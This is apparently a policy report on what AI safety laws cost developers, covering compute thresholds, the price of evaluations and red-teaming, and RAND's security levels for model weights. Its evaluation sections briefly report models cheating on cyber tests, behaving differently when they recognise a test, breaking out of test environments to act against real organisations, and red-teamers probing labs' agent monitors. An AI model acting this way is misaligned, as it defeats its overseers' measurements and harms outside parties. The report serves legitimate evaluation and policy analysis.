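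The laws require a large developer to describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, follow that description, and summarise the results whenever it releases a new frontier model. It would be hard to do this without testing anything, but the developer chooses the tests, and a vague description is easier to follow than a precise one. Skipping a test breaks the law only if the developer had promised to run it. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, which may limit the vagueness a little.

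The rules on securing model weights have the same structure. California and New York require large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights, but set no minimum level of security. The EU requires at least "adequate" security, but each developer has to work out what that means.

The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the new laws mostly meant adapting existing documents and procedures. A company that passes $500 million in revenue a few years from now may have to create them from scratch, so the laws could cost it more than they cost the companies that were already large when the laws passed.

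### Where three smaller labs fall

Few developers publish the number of operations they use, but outsiders can often estimate it. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations in training, N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

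Arcee AI, a US start-up with a few dozen employees, released a model called Trinity Large in January 2026. The company reported 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens. The rule gives

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 operations

The training compute for Arcee's model is about an eighth of the EU threshold for systemic risk and less than one-seventieth of the American threshold. The model therefore creates no obligations for Arcee under the three state laws. If Arcee offers it in Europe, the company has the basic duties of a provider of general-purpose models, with the concessions for open models.

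Mistral AI, a French company, is much bigger than Arcee but much smaller than OpenAI or Google. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2, a model from 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. A model trained with that much computation puts Mistral under Article 55 but outside the state laws. To come under the state laws, Mistral would have to train a model with about five times as much computation. It would then be in the lower tier, or in the upper tier if its revenue were high enough.

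Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is a less clear case. By 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without selling a product, and it has not said how much computing power it uses for training. If it has started a training run above 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer, but without substantial revenue it is not a large frontier developer. As long as it released no model, California would require it only to report incidents, make truthful statements and treat whistleblowers fairly. The EU's duties for providers start when a model goes on the European market, so they wouldn't apply yet.

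None of the three appears to face the full American duties, and only Mistral is clearly within range of the full European ones. A company can be much smaller than the market leaders and still have to test its models, but in Europe it needs tens of millions of dollars or more to reach that point. The tiny start-ups often cited in arguments against safety rules are exempt from testing in both places, unless the Commission singles out one of their models.

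### The falling price of reaching the threshold

That may change, because the thresholds count operations and the price of an operation keeps falling. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Suppose a developer gets 40 percent of that speed in practice and rents each chip for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

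or about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million. A run of 10^25 operations costs a tenth as much. The table shows what happens if the price falls by 30 percent a year, which is an assumption and not a forecast.

| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 operations (US states) | Cost of 10^25 operations (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | $13.9 million |
| 3 | $48 million | $4.8 million |
| 6 | $16 million | $1.6 million |

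After six years, reaching the American threshold would cost little more than reaching the European one does now. These figures cover one training run and leave out failed experiments, data and salaries. But they could be too high, because SB 53 counts every "integer or floating-point" operation equally, and a chip performs about twice as many per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer that trains in 8-bit might therefore cross the threshold for little more than half the price.

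In the United States, a developer with a smaller budget that crosses 10^26 operations enters only the lower tier, because the remaining requirements apply only to developers with $500 million in revenue. In the EU, the same developer would have to test and secure its model even if it had no revenue. New York's original test would have avoided this problem by exempting any training run that cost less than $100 million. Under the assumptions above, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $97 million after one year and would no longer be covered by that law, although the model would be no less capable.

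Better training methods have the opposite effect, because developers can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. A fixed threshold can then miss models that would have needed enough operations to exceed it a few years earlier. It also misses a small developer who removes the safeguards from someone else's open model, a danger that company size doesn't predict.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", so that the terms continue to refer to models at the frontier and companies with ample resources. The department must also consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it. Only the legislature can change the definitions, and if it doesn't, the compute threshold will cover cheaper and cheaper projects.

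### Whether companies will stay below the thresholds

Banks bunched below $10 billion in assets to avoid Dodd-Frank's extra duties, and AI developers might do the same. The compute threshold is the easier one to avoid, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls roughly as the 0.05 power of the computing used. If that holds, cutting a run by 5 percent raises the error by only about 0.3 percent:

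0.95^(−0.05) ≈ 1.003

A developer planning a training run slightly above 10^26 operations could shrink it below that threshold and lose almost nothing. But it would also gain little, because the lower American tier requires only a short description of the model and a few other light duties. A developer slightly above the EU's threshold has a stronger incentive to shrink its run, because it would avoid testing and security requirements, although the Commission could still designate the model.

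The revenue threshold brings heavier duties but is much harder to stay below. A company would have to turn away customers year after year, probably while its competitors were growing quickly. Splitting into two companies wouldn't help, since the laws add up the revenue of affiliates. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company can usually tell in advance that the extra duties will apply. Latham & Watkins advise developers to start building compliance systems before they reach the thresholds, so part of the cost may fall on companies that the laws still exempt.

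Supporters of these laws can reply that hardly any company is close enough to a threshold for this to matter. That is convincing at present for the full American duties. Only a company that has already trained a model above 10^26 operations has any reason to hold its revenue below $500 million, and the Carnegie Endowment counted just five to ten US firms that make frontier systems. The reply is weaker for the EU threshold, since Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and falling prices will weaken it further. Any avoidance would also be harder to detect than it was among banks, because there are so few companies and most AI developers don't disclose how much computing they use.

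## What evaluations and red-teaming cost, and what drives the cost

Testing a model can cost less than a dollar or several million, depending on what counts as a test. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations and red-teaming but doesn't specify how much a developer must spend, and the American state laws mostly let large developers choose their own tests. The cost of complying therefore depends on how thorough the tests are and how much testing a company has to repeat for each new model.

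### The parts of a testing programme

A company needs tasks for the model to attempt, specialists to run them and interpret the results, and computing power. It may also bring in outside experts. These costs behave differently:

| Part of the programme | How the cost behaves |
|---|---|
| Designing tests and building places to run them | Mostly fixed per company, but returns when models outgrow the tests |
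| Specialist staff | A minimum team is fixed per company; more models or more kinds of danger add people in steps |
| Computing | Arises with each model and rises with the length of the tasks |
| Outside experts | Mostly arises with each model and rises with the depth of the assessment |
| Repeat runs | Arise with each model and rise when it succeeds rarely or erratically |

A rough formula for the yearly cost is

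C = F + m × (S + t × r × c)

Here F is the fixed cost of tests, equipment and permanent staff, and m is the number of models the company tests in a year. For each model, S is the cost of extra staff time and outside experts, t is the number of tasks, r is the number of runs per task, and c is the computing cost of one run.

The number of customers isn't in the formula, because two models with the same abilities need the same tests even if one has a thousand users and the other has a hundred million. Nearly the whole cost is therefore fixed relative to sales, though a popular model may need more work after release because more people will try to get around its safeguards.

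Only F stays the same however many models a company tests. Suppose that F is $1.5 million, S is $300,000, and the company runs 170 tasks on each model, six times each, at $20 a run. Computing then costs about $20,000 per model. A company that tests one model a year spends $1.82 million. A company that tests four spends more in total, $2.78 million, but only about $700,000 per model. These figures are invented, and most developers don't publish real ones.

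### Running a public benchmark

The cheapest way to evaluate a model is to run it on a benchmark that someone else has already built. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. The EvalEval Coalition, which promotes the sharing of test results, collected published costs in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Its main example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, meaning models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. The project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models across nine benchmarks, which is less than $2 per run and about $4,400 per model.

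Costs vary widely around these averages. Running one agent on all the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost as much as $2,829.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Cost of one full evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | Answer questions in 42 scenarios | $85–$10,926 for models behind a paid interface |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handle airline customers' requests | $0.31–$180 |
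| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions using tools | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

Part of the range comes from model prices. In the coalition's comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per unit of input as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, also affects cost. In one comparison, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold across agent set-ups.

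Spending more doesn't reliably give a better measurement of what a model can do. One agent's GAIA run cost about $2,800 and scored 28.5 percent, while another agent scored 57.6 percent for $1,686. A developer that picks a poor scaffold can therefore pay more and still underestimate what its model can do.

The nine benchmarks on the leaderboard cover coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They are a useful guide to computing costs, but they do not amount to a dangerous-capability assessment. A developer could spend $4,400 running them and learn little about whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

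### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Question-and-answer tests are easy to shorten because many of their questions are redundant. If models that get one question right nearly always get another right, asking both adds little. Researchers cut MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 percent. Cutting the computation for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 barely changed the ranking of models.

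Agent benchmarks contain far fewer tasks, and each takes much longer. An agent reproducing a research paper may work for 12 hours, and stopping it after one hour would remove most of what the test is meant to measure. Results also depend more on chance, because one early mistake can spoil a long run. The best method the coalition found reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 by keeping only tasks of medium difficulty, which 30 to 70 percent of earlier attempts had solved.

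If each question on a 14,000-question exam costs one cent, shortening the exam to 100 questions cuts the bill from $140 to $1. In PaperBench, the agent's attempts cost about $400 for each of 20 papers, or $8,000 in total. A 3.5-fold reduction would still leave a bill of nearly $2,300. There is no general method for shortening tests that require the agent to train models.

Safety tests may be even harder to shorten, because these methods are designed to preserve the ranking of models, while a safety test has to show whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing at all. Dropping the hardest tasks may barely affect the ranking, even though those tasks are the most likely to reveal a new ability.

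### How the computing budget changes the result

An evaluator has to decide how long an agent may keep trying, and usually sets the limit as a number of tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied the effect of this limit in *More compute, more capability*. About 8 percent of the study's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with a limit of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million.

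AISI summarises the results as a time horizon, which here means the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The leading models had a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Increasing the token budget 20-fold therefore lengthened the same models' measured horizon about sevenfold.

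At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the smaller token budget costs at most $25 per attempt and the larger one at most $500. One attempt at each of 78 tasks would cost up to $1,950 with the smaller budget and $39,000 with the larger. Many attempts would finish before using up their tokens, so the real bills would be lower, but the difference is large enough to tempt a developer that is short of money. The American laws let developers design their own tests, so a developer could save money by choosing the smaller token budget, which also makes the model look less dangerous.

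More computing helps most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. Cyber tests, which matter a great deal for safety, are therefore among the most expensive to run properly. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

Harder tasks also need larger token budgets. Across 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the time a task takes a human multiplied the tokens needed by roughly 1.6 to 2 (a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1). AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a small company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

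### How many runs are enough

A single run is weak evidence, because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. On one customer service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Running every test on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to roughly $320,000.

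A business that wants a dependable assistant cares whether the agent succeeds every time. For dangerous abilities, one success may be enough, since an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2 percent, six runs have only an 11 percent chance of revealing the ability, and reaching a 95 percent chance takes 149 runs. Those runs cost little at a few cents each, but at $168 each, the cost of the cyber test described below, they come to about $25,000 for a single task.

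Evaluators can save money by stopping a test once the result is clear. In AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a tool that does this avoided between 57 and 97 percent of the planned runs without noticeably changing the scores. The trials used public benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The savings would be smaller if fewer runs were planned. The tool also needs more data when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, so it will probably save least in tests for rare, dangerous successes, which matter most.

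### What it costs to build a realistic test

Building a test can cost much more than running it, as with Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber test. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

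| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If the average run cost about as much as the median one, the 23 runs cost less than $7,000 in total. The fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. If five people worked for the five months it took to build the range, at $15,000 a month each, their pay alone would be $375,000, more than 50 times the cost of the runs. The team size is a guess, but building the range would still cost much more than the runs with half as many people.

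Equipment is a smaller expense. ATT&CK Evaluations, a programme that tests security products against simulated attacks, estimates that hosting one of its networks around the clock costs roughly $6,000 to $10,000 a month. Five months would cost $30,000 to $50,000.

Building a convincing copy of a company network takes unusual skills, and the people who have them are mostly busy defending real networks. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that public hacking puzzles usually involve a few Linux machines on a simple network, whereas a company network has several operating systems, firewalls, misleading clues and staff watching for intruders. Players also post solutions to the public puzzles online, where a model may have learned them.

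Evaluators also need to know how hard their tasks are for people. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, hires professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt the same tasks as the models for its time-horizon measurements. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports 558 such attempts, of which 286 succeeded. If a task takes 16 hours and the professional earns $100 an hour, each attempt costs $1,600. Because failed attempts must be paid for too, each successful one costs about $3,100 at that success rate. Three successful attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost nearly $470,000.

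Some tests need expensive material. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described a request to the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said his team would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

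A test with 20 such flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. The flaws might not stay useful for long, because a flaw loses most of its value as test material once the software's maker fixes it or someone describes it online. One AI company told Canal that its model could instead look for new flaws on the open internet, which would save the money but could put real systems at risk.

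The Zero Energy range may offer a safer way to avoid the purchase. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the range had no planted route, so the models had to find their own. But if no model gets in, the evaluators can't be sure that a way in exists, which makes a failure harder to interpret.

A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities also has to keep the model contained. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October 2026 it described how it had made its test environment more secure. Containment is largely a fixed cost, because a small lab that runs one dangerous test needs much the same isolation as a large lab that runs a hundred.

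### Specialist staff and outside assessors

Computers do only part of the work even when the tests already exist. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures a new model:

1. Staff set up access to the model and learn how it behaves.
2. They try different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, to bring out the model's full ability. Evaluators call this elicitation.
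3. They run the main tasks six times each, about 1,000 runs in all.
4. They check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens. Several people review the suspicious runs.

The runs should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Faulty tasks and equipment cause some of the delay because people have to find and fix the faults.

The checking is necessary because models often look for shortcuts. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says they can and do. An automatic score may therefore be too high because the model found the answer without doing the task, or too low because it held back.

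Red-teaming depends even more on people. Ghanem described specialists at AISI who give a model hints on a hard cyber task to see what it needs to solve it. They also question the model without a fixed plan, because a new model may have abilities that no existing test covers. METR has reported the time spent on related work, in which people tried to get past the systems a company uses to monitor its own AI agents. One person spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems, and two people spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found new weaknesses. Most companies can afford three to six weeks of one person's time, but few people can do this work well.

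Organisations that test many models need permanent teams. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and it had studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, which works out to roughly two researcher-years per system. This figure is too crude to use as a price, because the researchers also develop methods and build tools, and the team's size changed, but it suggests that thorough testing takes far more work than running a public benchmark. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026 to pay for evaluations and several other kinds of research.

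Few prices are available for complete outside assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives rough estimates for four levels of assurance, meaning how far a reader can rely on the assessor's conclusion.

| Level | What the assessors do | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test the model from outside for a few weeks to a few months, and rely heavily on what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
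| 2, moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, red-teaming in depth and reading internal records | $1 million or more |
| 3 and 4, high and very high | Watch the company continuously, with full access to its models | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal describes these figures as loose estimates with "very high uncertainty" and considers level 4 infeasible today. It recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced systems. Even level 1 would cost around 70 to 135 times the $4,400 that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent per model. Most of the difference is probably labor, since the work is largely designing private tests, interviewing staff and judging evidence.

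Labour may not always be the largest cost. In an early protocol for testing whether models could act dangerously on their own, METR (2024) recommended a computing budget of at least twice what a human would be paid to do the task. For a task that takes a person 128 hours at $100 an hour, that is at least $25,600 per run. METR thought a small team could complete the assessment in about a month with a few million dollars. If tests keep getting longer and models use the whole budget, computing could cost more than wages. Zero Energy is evidence against this, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would pay for less than two hours of work at $100 an hour.

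None of the state laws requires an assessment like those in the table. Illinois's yearly audit covers only compliance with the law, so it may well be cheaper.

A developer may also pay less than the full cost of the tests on its models. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have provided access and tokens. Three of the nine evaluation reports it published in 2025 covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone could download, and were produced without the developers' involvement. But outside testers choose which models to study, and a small lab can't count on being chosen. Limited access can also restrict their tests. Testers told Axios that they sometimes had days instead of weeks, and often shared a single connection to the model with a usage cap that a developer testing its own model doesn't face.

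### Rising costs at the frontier

Tests keep becoming too easy for the most capable models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and AISI then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, was completed the first time AISI tried the two Astra models on it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it to "hold for a lot longer", Constantin reported. METR enlarged its set of software tasks in January 2026, and within weeks its *Progress Report* called the new set nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. By May, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

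Test design is therefore a fixed cost that a leading company has to pay repeatedly. A $375,000 range costs about $190,000 a year if it stays useful for two years, but $750,000 a year if the company has to replace it every six months. The replacement will probably also be harder to build.

Longer tasks also need more computing power. AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If test tasks lengthened at the same rate, they would be almost six times as long after a year, and each run would need about 3.5 to six times as many tokens, based on the relationship AISI found between task length and token use. Newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens, which would offset part of the increase.

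Testing more often also raises the cost. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued in remarks quoted by Axios that outsiders should test models during training, because a badly behaved model can cause harm before its release. A company that tested five versions of a model during training would pay for computing and review five times, but would build the tests only once.

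### Falling costs behind the frontier

The price of any given ability, by contrast, is falling. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, though he was not sure so fast a decline would continue. On Zero Energy, the median cost fell by 61 percent from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Cottier also expected that testing the newest abilities thoroughly would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

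Testing costs less for a lab a year or two behind the leaders, because a model that reaches last year's level is typically much cheaper to run than last year's leading model was. The lab can also stop testing sooner. In December 2026, for example, a lab one year behind has a model about as capable as the best of December 2025, when no model had yet completed The Last Ones. If its model fails that range with a generous token budget, the lab has little reason to try Zero Energy.

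For a lab two years behind, even simpler tests might be enough. METR suggested in 2024 that a model with a horizon below one hour on METR's tasks was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe by acting autonomously. Kwa and colleagues put the best model of early 2025 at about 50 minutes, though they calculated the horizon differently. METR's rule was provisional, and the lab would need separate tests for dangers it does not cover, such as advice on biological weapons.

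When computing gets cheaper, the total cost of an assessment falls by a smaller percentage, because wages don't fall with computing prices. Suppose an assessment takes $400,000 of expert time and $40,000 of computing. If the price of computing falls by 90 percent, the total falls from $440,000 to $404,000, or about 8 percent.

Cheaper computing can leave an evaluation's computing bill unchanged, because a test should give the model about as much computing as a determined attacker could afford. If the price of a token falls by 90%, an attacker with $1,000 can buy ten times as many tokens, so an evaluator imitating that attacker still has to spend $1,000.

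Being behind the leaders also doesn't keep a model harmless for long. AISI found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A lab that stays one year behind will have a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by late 2027 and will need tests as hard as Zero Energy. Those tests will exist by then, but the lab will save the cost of building them only if their owners let it use them.

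The law may not let a lab rely on older tests. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires evaluation methods that reflect "the state of the art", and it makes no exception for providers with less advanced models. If the European Commission takes this to mean the best methods for a model of the lab's level, a lab behind the leaders can use cheaper tests. If it expects every provider to use the leading companies' methods, the lab will have to pay for much of the same expertise.

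## What it costs to protect model weights from theft

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief might run a stolen copy without the developer's safeguards for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The cost of preventing theft depends on which thieves a developer tries to stop, and the EU requires "adequate" protection without specifying which.

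### RAND's five security levels

RAND divided attackers into five groups by their skill and resources. For each group, it defined a security level (SL), which is the protection needed to stop most of that group's attacks. It also listed measures a system at each level should have.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, a cloud provider's physical security |
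| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Few ways to reach the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

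RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing employees and breaking into a building. A strong defence against one doesn't make up for a weak defence against another, because a thief may need only one that works. A small lab that wants SL3 therefore has to defend against much the same attacks as a large one.

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. So even if every measure had a price, nobody could say with confidence what it would cost to keep such a state out.

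### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from frontier labs, has since drafted a standard for it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Labs would have to start now on buildings and chips, which take years to plan.

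RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that developers could build an SL5 data centre today with proven technology. But the design is only for running finished models, with fixed software and limited outside connections. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The report doesn't show that a company could train new models and serve millions of customers at SL5.

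Standards for less extreme protection are also at an early stage. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres. The US standards agency NIST has since released draft guidance on the subject, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. NIST's agenda for a July workshop (2026) listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 draft.

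Companies don't publish ratings on RAND's scale, so it is hard to tell which level each one meets. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3. The speaker added that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, which would fall short of SL2. This is one insider's estimate and is well over a year old. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, also puts current best practice below SL5.

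### How the cost of each measure grows

The table compares the main measures at SL3, from RAND's list, with those at SL5, from RAND and the Task Force's draft. The last column is an inference from what each measure involves.

| Measure | At SL3 | At SL5 | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard | Only tested and signed code runs near the weights, and two people approve critical operations | Mostly fixed, though approvals grow with staff |
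| Hardware | Separate devices for the weights, from carefully chosen suppliers | Tamper-resistant chips that protect the weights even from their own host computer, in shielded racks | Number of servers |
| Staff vetting | A programme to detect disloyal employees | Five tiers of vetting, with interviews of staff and their references for the most sensitive jobs | Number of staff with access |
| Monitoring | Automatic alerts, manual review of sensitive access, and repeated break-in attempts by an elite outside team | Intensive monitoring of people with the most access | A minimum team, then staff and servers |
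| Networks | Central, restricted storage for the weights | No outside connections, and a further closed-off area for the weights | Number of sites |
| Buildings | Data centres guarded or locked, and searched for intruders and devices | Shielded rooms with double-door entrances and a fast response to alarms | Number of sites |

Access control is the closest to a fixed cost, because the software that lets researchers use the weights without copying them costs about the same to write for ten researchers as for a thousand.

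Monitoring also has a fixed minimum. From SL2 upwards, RAND expects qualified security staff to be constantly available. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, or about five with holidays. At an assumed $250,000 each, that is $1.25 million a year for a lab of any size. The five would be 10 percent of the staff at a lab with 50 employees and 0.1 percent at one with 5,000. (Having people on call at home would be cheaper.)

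Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. In an earlier version, Anthropic expected that meeting one of its security standards would take roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees. If that percentage held at every size, security would be a variable cost, requiring two to five people at a lab of 50 and 250 to 500 at a company of 5,000. But this is one company's estimate for itself, and a small lab might need a larger share of its staff because two people can't keep watch around the clock.

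Buildings and networks add costs at every site. Under the SL5 draft, each site needs its own shielded rooms, alarms and secure entrances, and two people with the highest internal clearance must be present in the protected area. Even a lab with one site needs at least nine such people to staff that area day and night, and a lab with five sites would need about 45.

The hardware has a large fixed cost that falls mainly on chip makers, who have to design the security features years in advance. A small lab has little influence over those designs, but it can buy a finished secure chip without paying for the whole design. Government could also pay for some of this research. In 2025, IFP published a proposal by Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 report, for a national effort to reach SL5.

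### Security also slows a lab down

Some of the cost is lost productivity, which doesn't appear in the security budget. RAND expects SL4 to require sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than lower levels do. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that security good enough to stop a state would slow research a lot. If new procedures take 10 percent of researchers' time, and each researcher costs $500,000 a year, a lab with 20 researchers loses $1 million a year and one with 1,000 loses $50 million. This loss grows with the number of researchers and could exceed the cost of guards and software.

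The SL5 draft could also burden the largest labs more than smaller ones. Each closed-off area for weights must be in a single building, and large transfers between buildings must travel on encrypted storage devices. These rules would not hinder a lab that trains in one building, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that they could make it infeasible to train one model across distant data centres.

Responding to a suspected theft also costs more at a larger lab. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that stopping to investigate wastes computing time. At $2 per chip-hour, a one-day pause costs $480,000 with 10,000 chips and $24,000 with 500.

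### Whether security is the most fixed of the three duties

One might expect the cost of security to vary less with company size than the costs of evaluations and red-teaming. If a lab with 50 staff and a company with 5,000 have equally capable models, the same governments and criminals have reason to steal both. A thief can also use the same flaw in common software against either. RAND mentions $500,000 as a possible price for a flaw that lets attackers run code through the Chrome browser, and a state that already has one can use it repeatedly at little extra cost.

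That argument applies to labs with equally valuable weights, but most small labs are behind the leaders. The best open-weight models trail the leading models by only a few months on cyber tasks, and a lab whose model is no better than those has little that a foreign government would need to steal. SL2 might be enough for such a lab, while a leader needs SL4 or SL5.

Large labs also have more to protect. Every extra copy of the weights is another target, and training produces many. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which the Foundation for American Innovation describes as portable copies of the model, so that they can resume a run after a failure. More employees mean more passwords to steal and more people to bribe. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could be secure only if the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

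As a lab grows, its other secrets are even harder to contain than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that knowledge of how to build better models is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

Selling more of a model can make its weights harder to protect, as a limit on outgoing data shows. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second. Copying them through that connection takes

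10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds

or about 12 days, which gives the lab time to notice. One megabyte per second is still enough for roughly 250,000 tokens of text per second. But a company that needs 100 times as much output and raises the limit to match would give a thief the whole file in under three hours. It could instead divide the work among 100 separate systems that each keep the original limit, but then it has 100 systems to secure. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and how much they would disrupt normal use.

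Evaluations and red-teaming are closer to fixed costs than security is, because testing a model costs the same whether it runs on ten servers or 10,000, while protecting its weights costs more as the number of servers grows. Security may still have the highest minimum cost of the three, at least for a lab that wants SL4 or SL5.

### The Pentagon's cost estimates

There appears to be no published estimate of the full cost of reaching SL3, SL4 or SL5. RAND says only that cost and effort rise significantly with each level.

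The nearest figures come from the US Department of Defense, which requires its contractors to protect sensitive information under a scheme called Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). RAND's list of measures for SL3 includes those in CMMC Level 3, the strictest of the scheme's three levels. DefenseScoop reported the department's estimates for small organisations, and Potomac Officers Club's *DoD Releases Cost Projections for CMMC 2.0 Implementation* reported those for large ones.

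| Estimated cost of CMMC Level 3 | Small organisation | Large organisation | Large relative to small |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off engineering | $2.7 million | $21.1 million | 7.8 times |
| Engineering in each later year | $490,000 | $4.1 million | 8.4 times |
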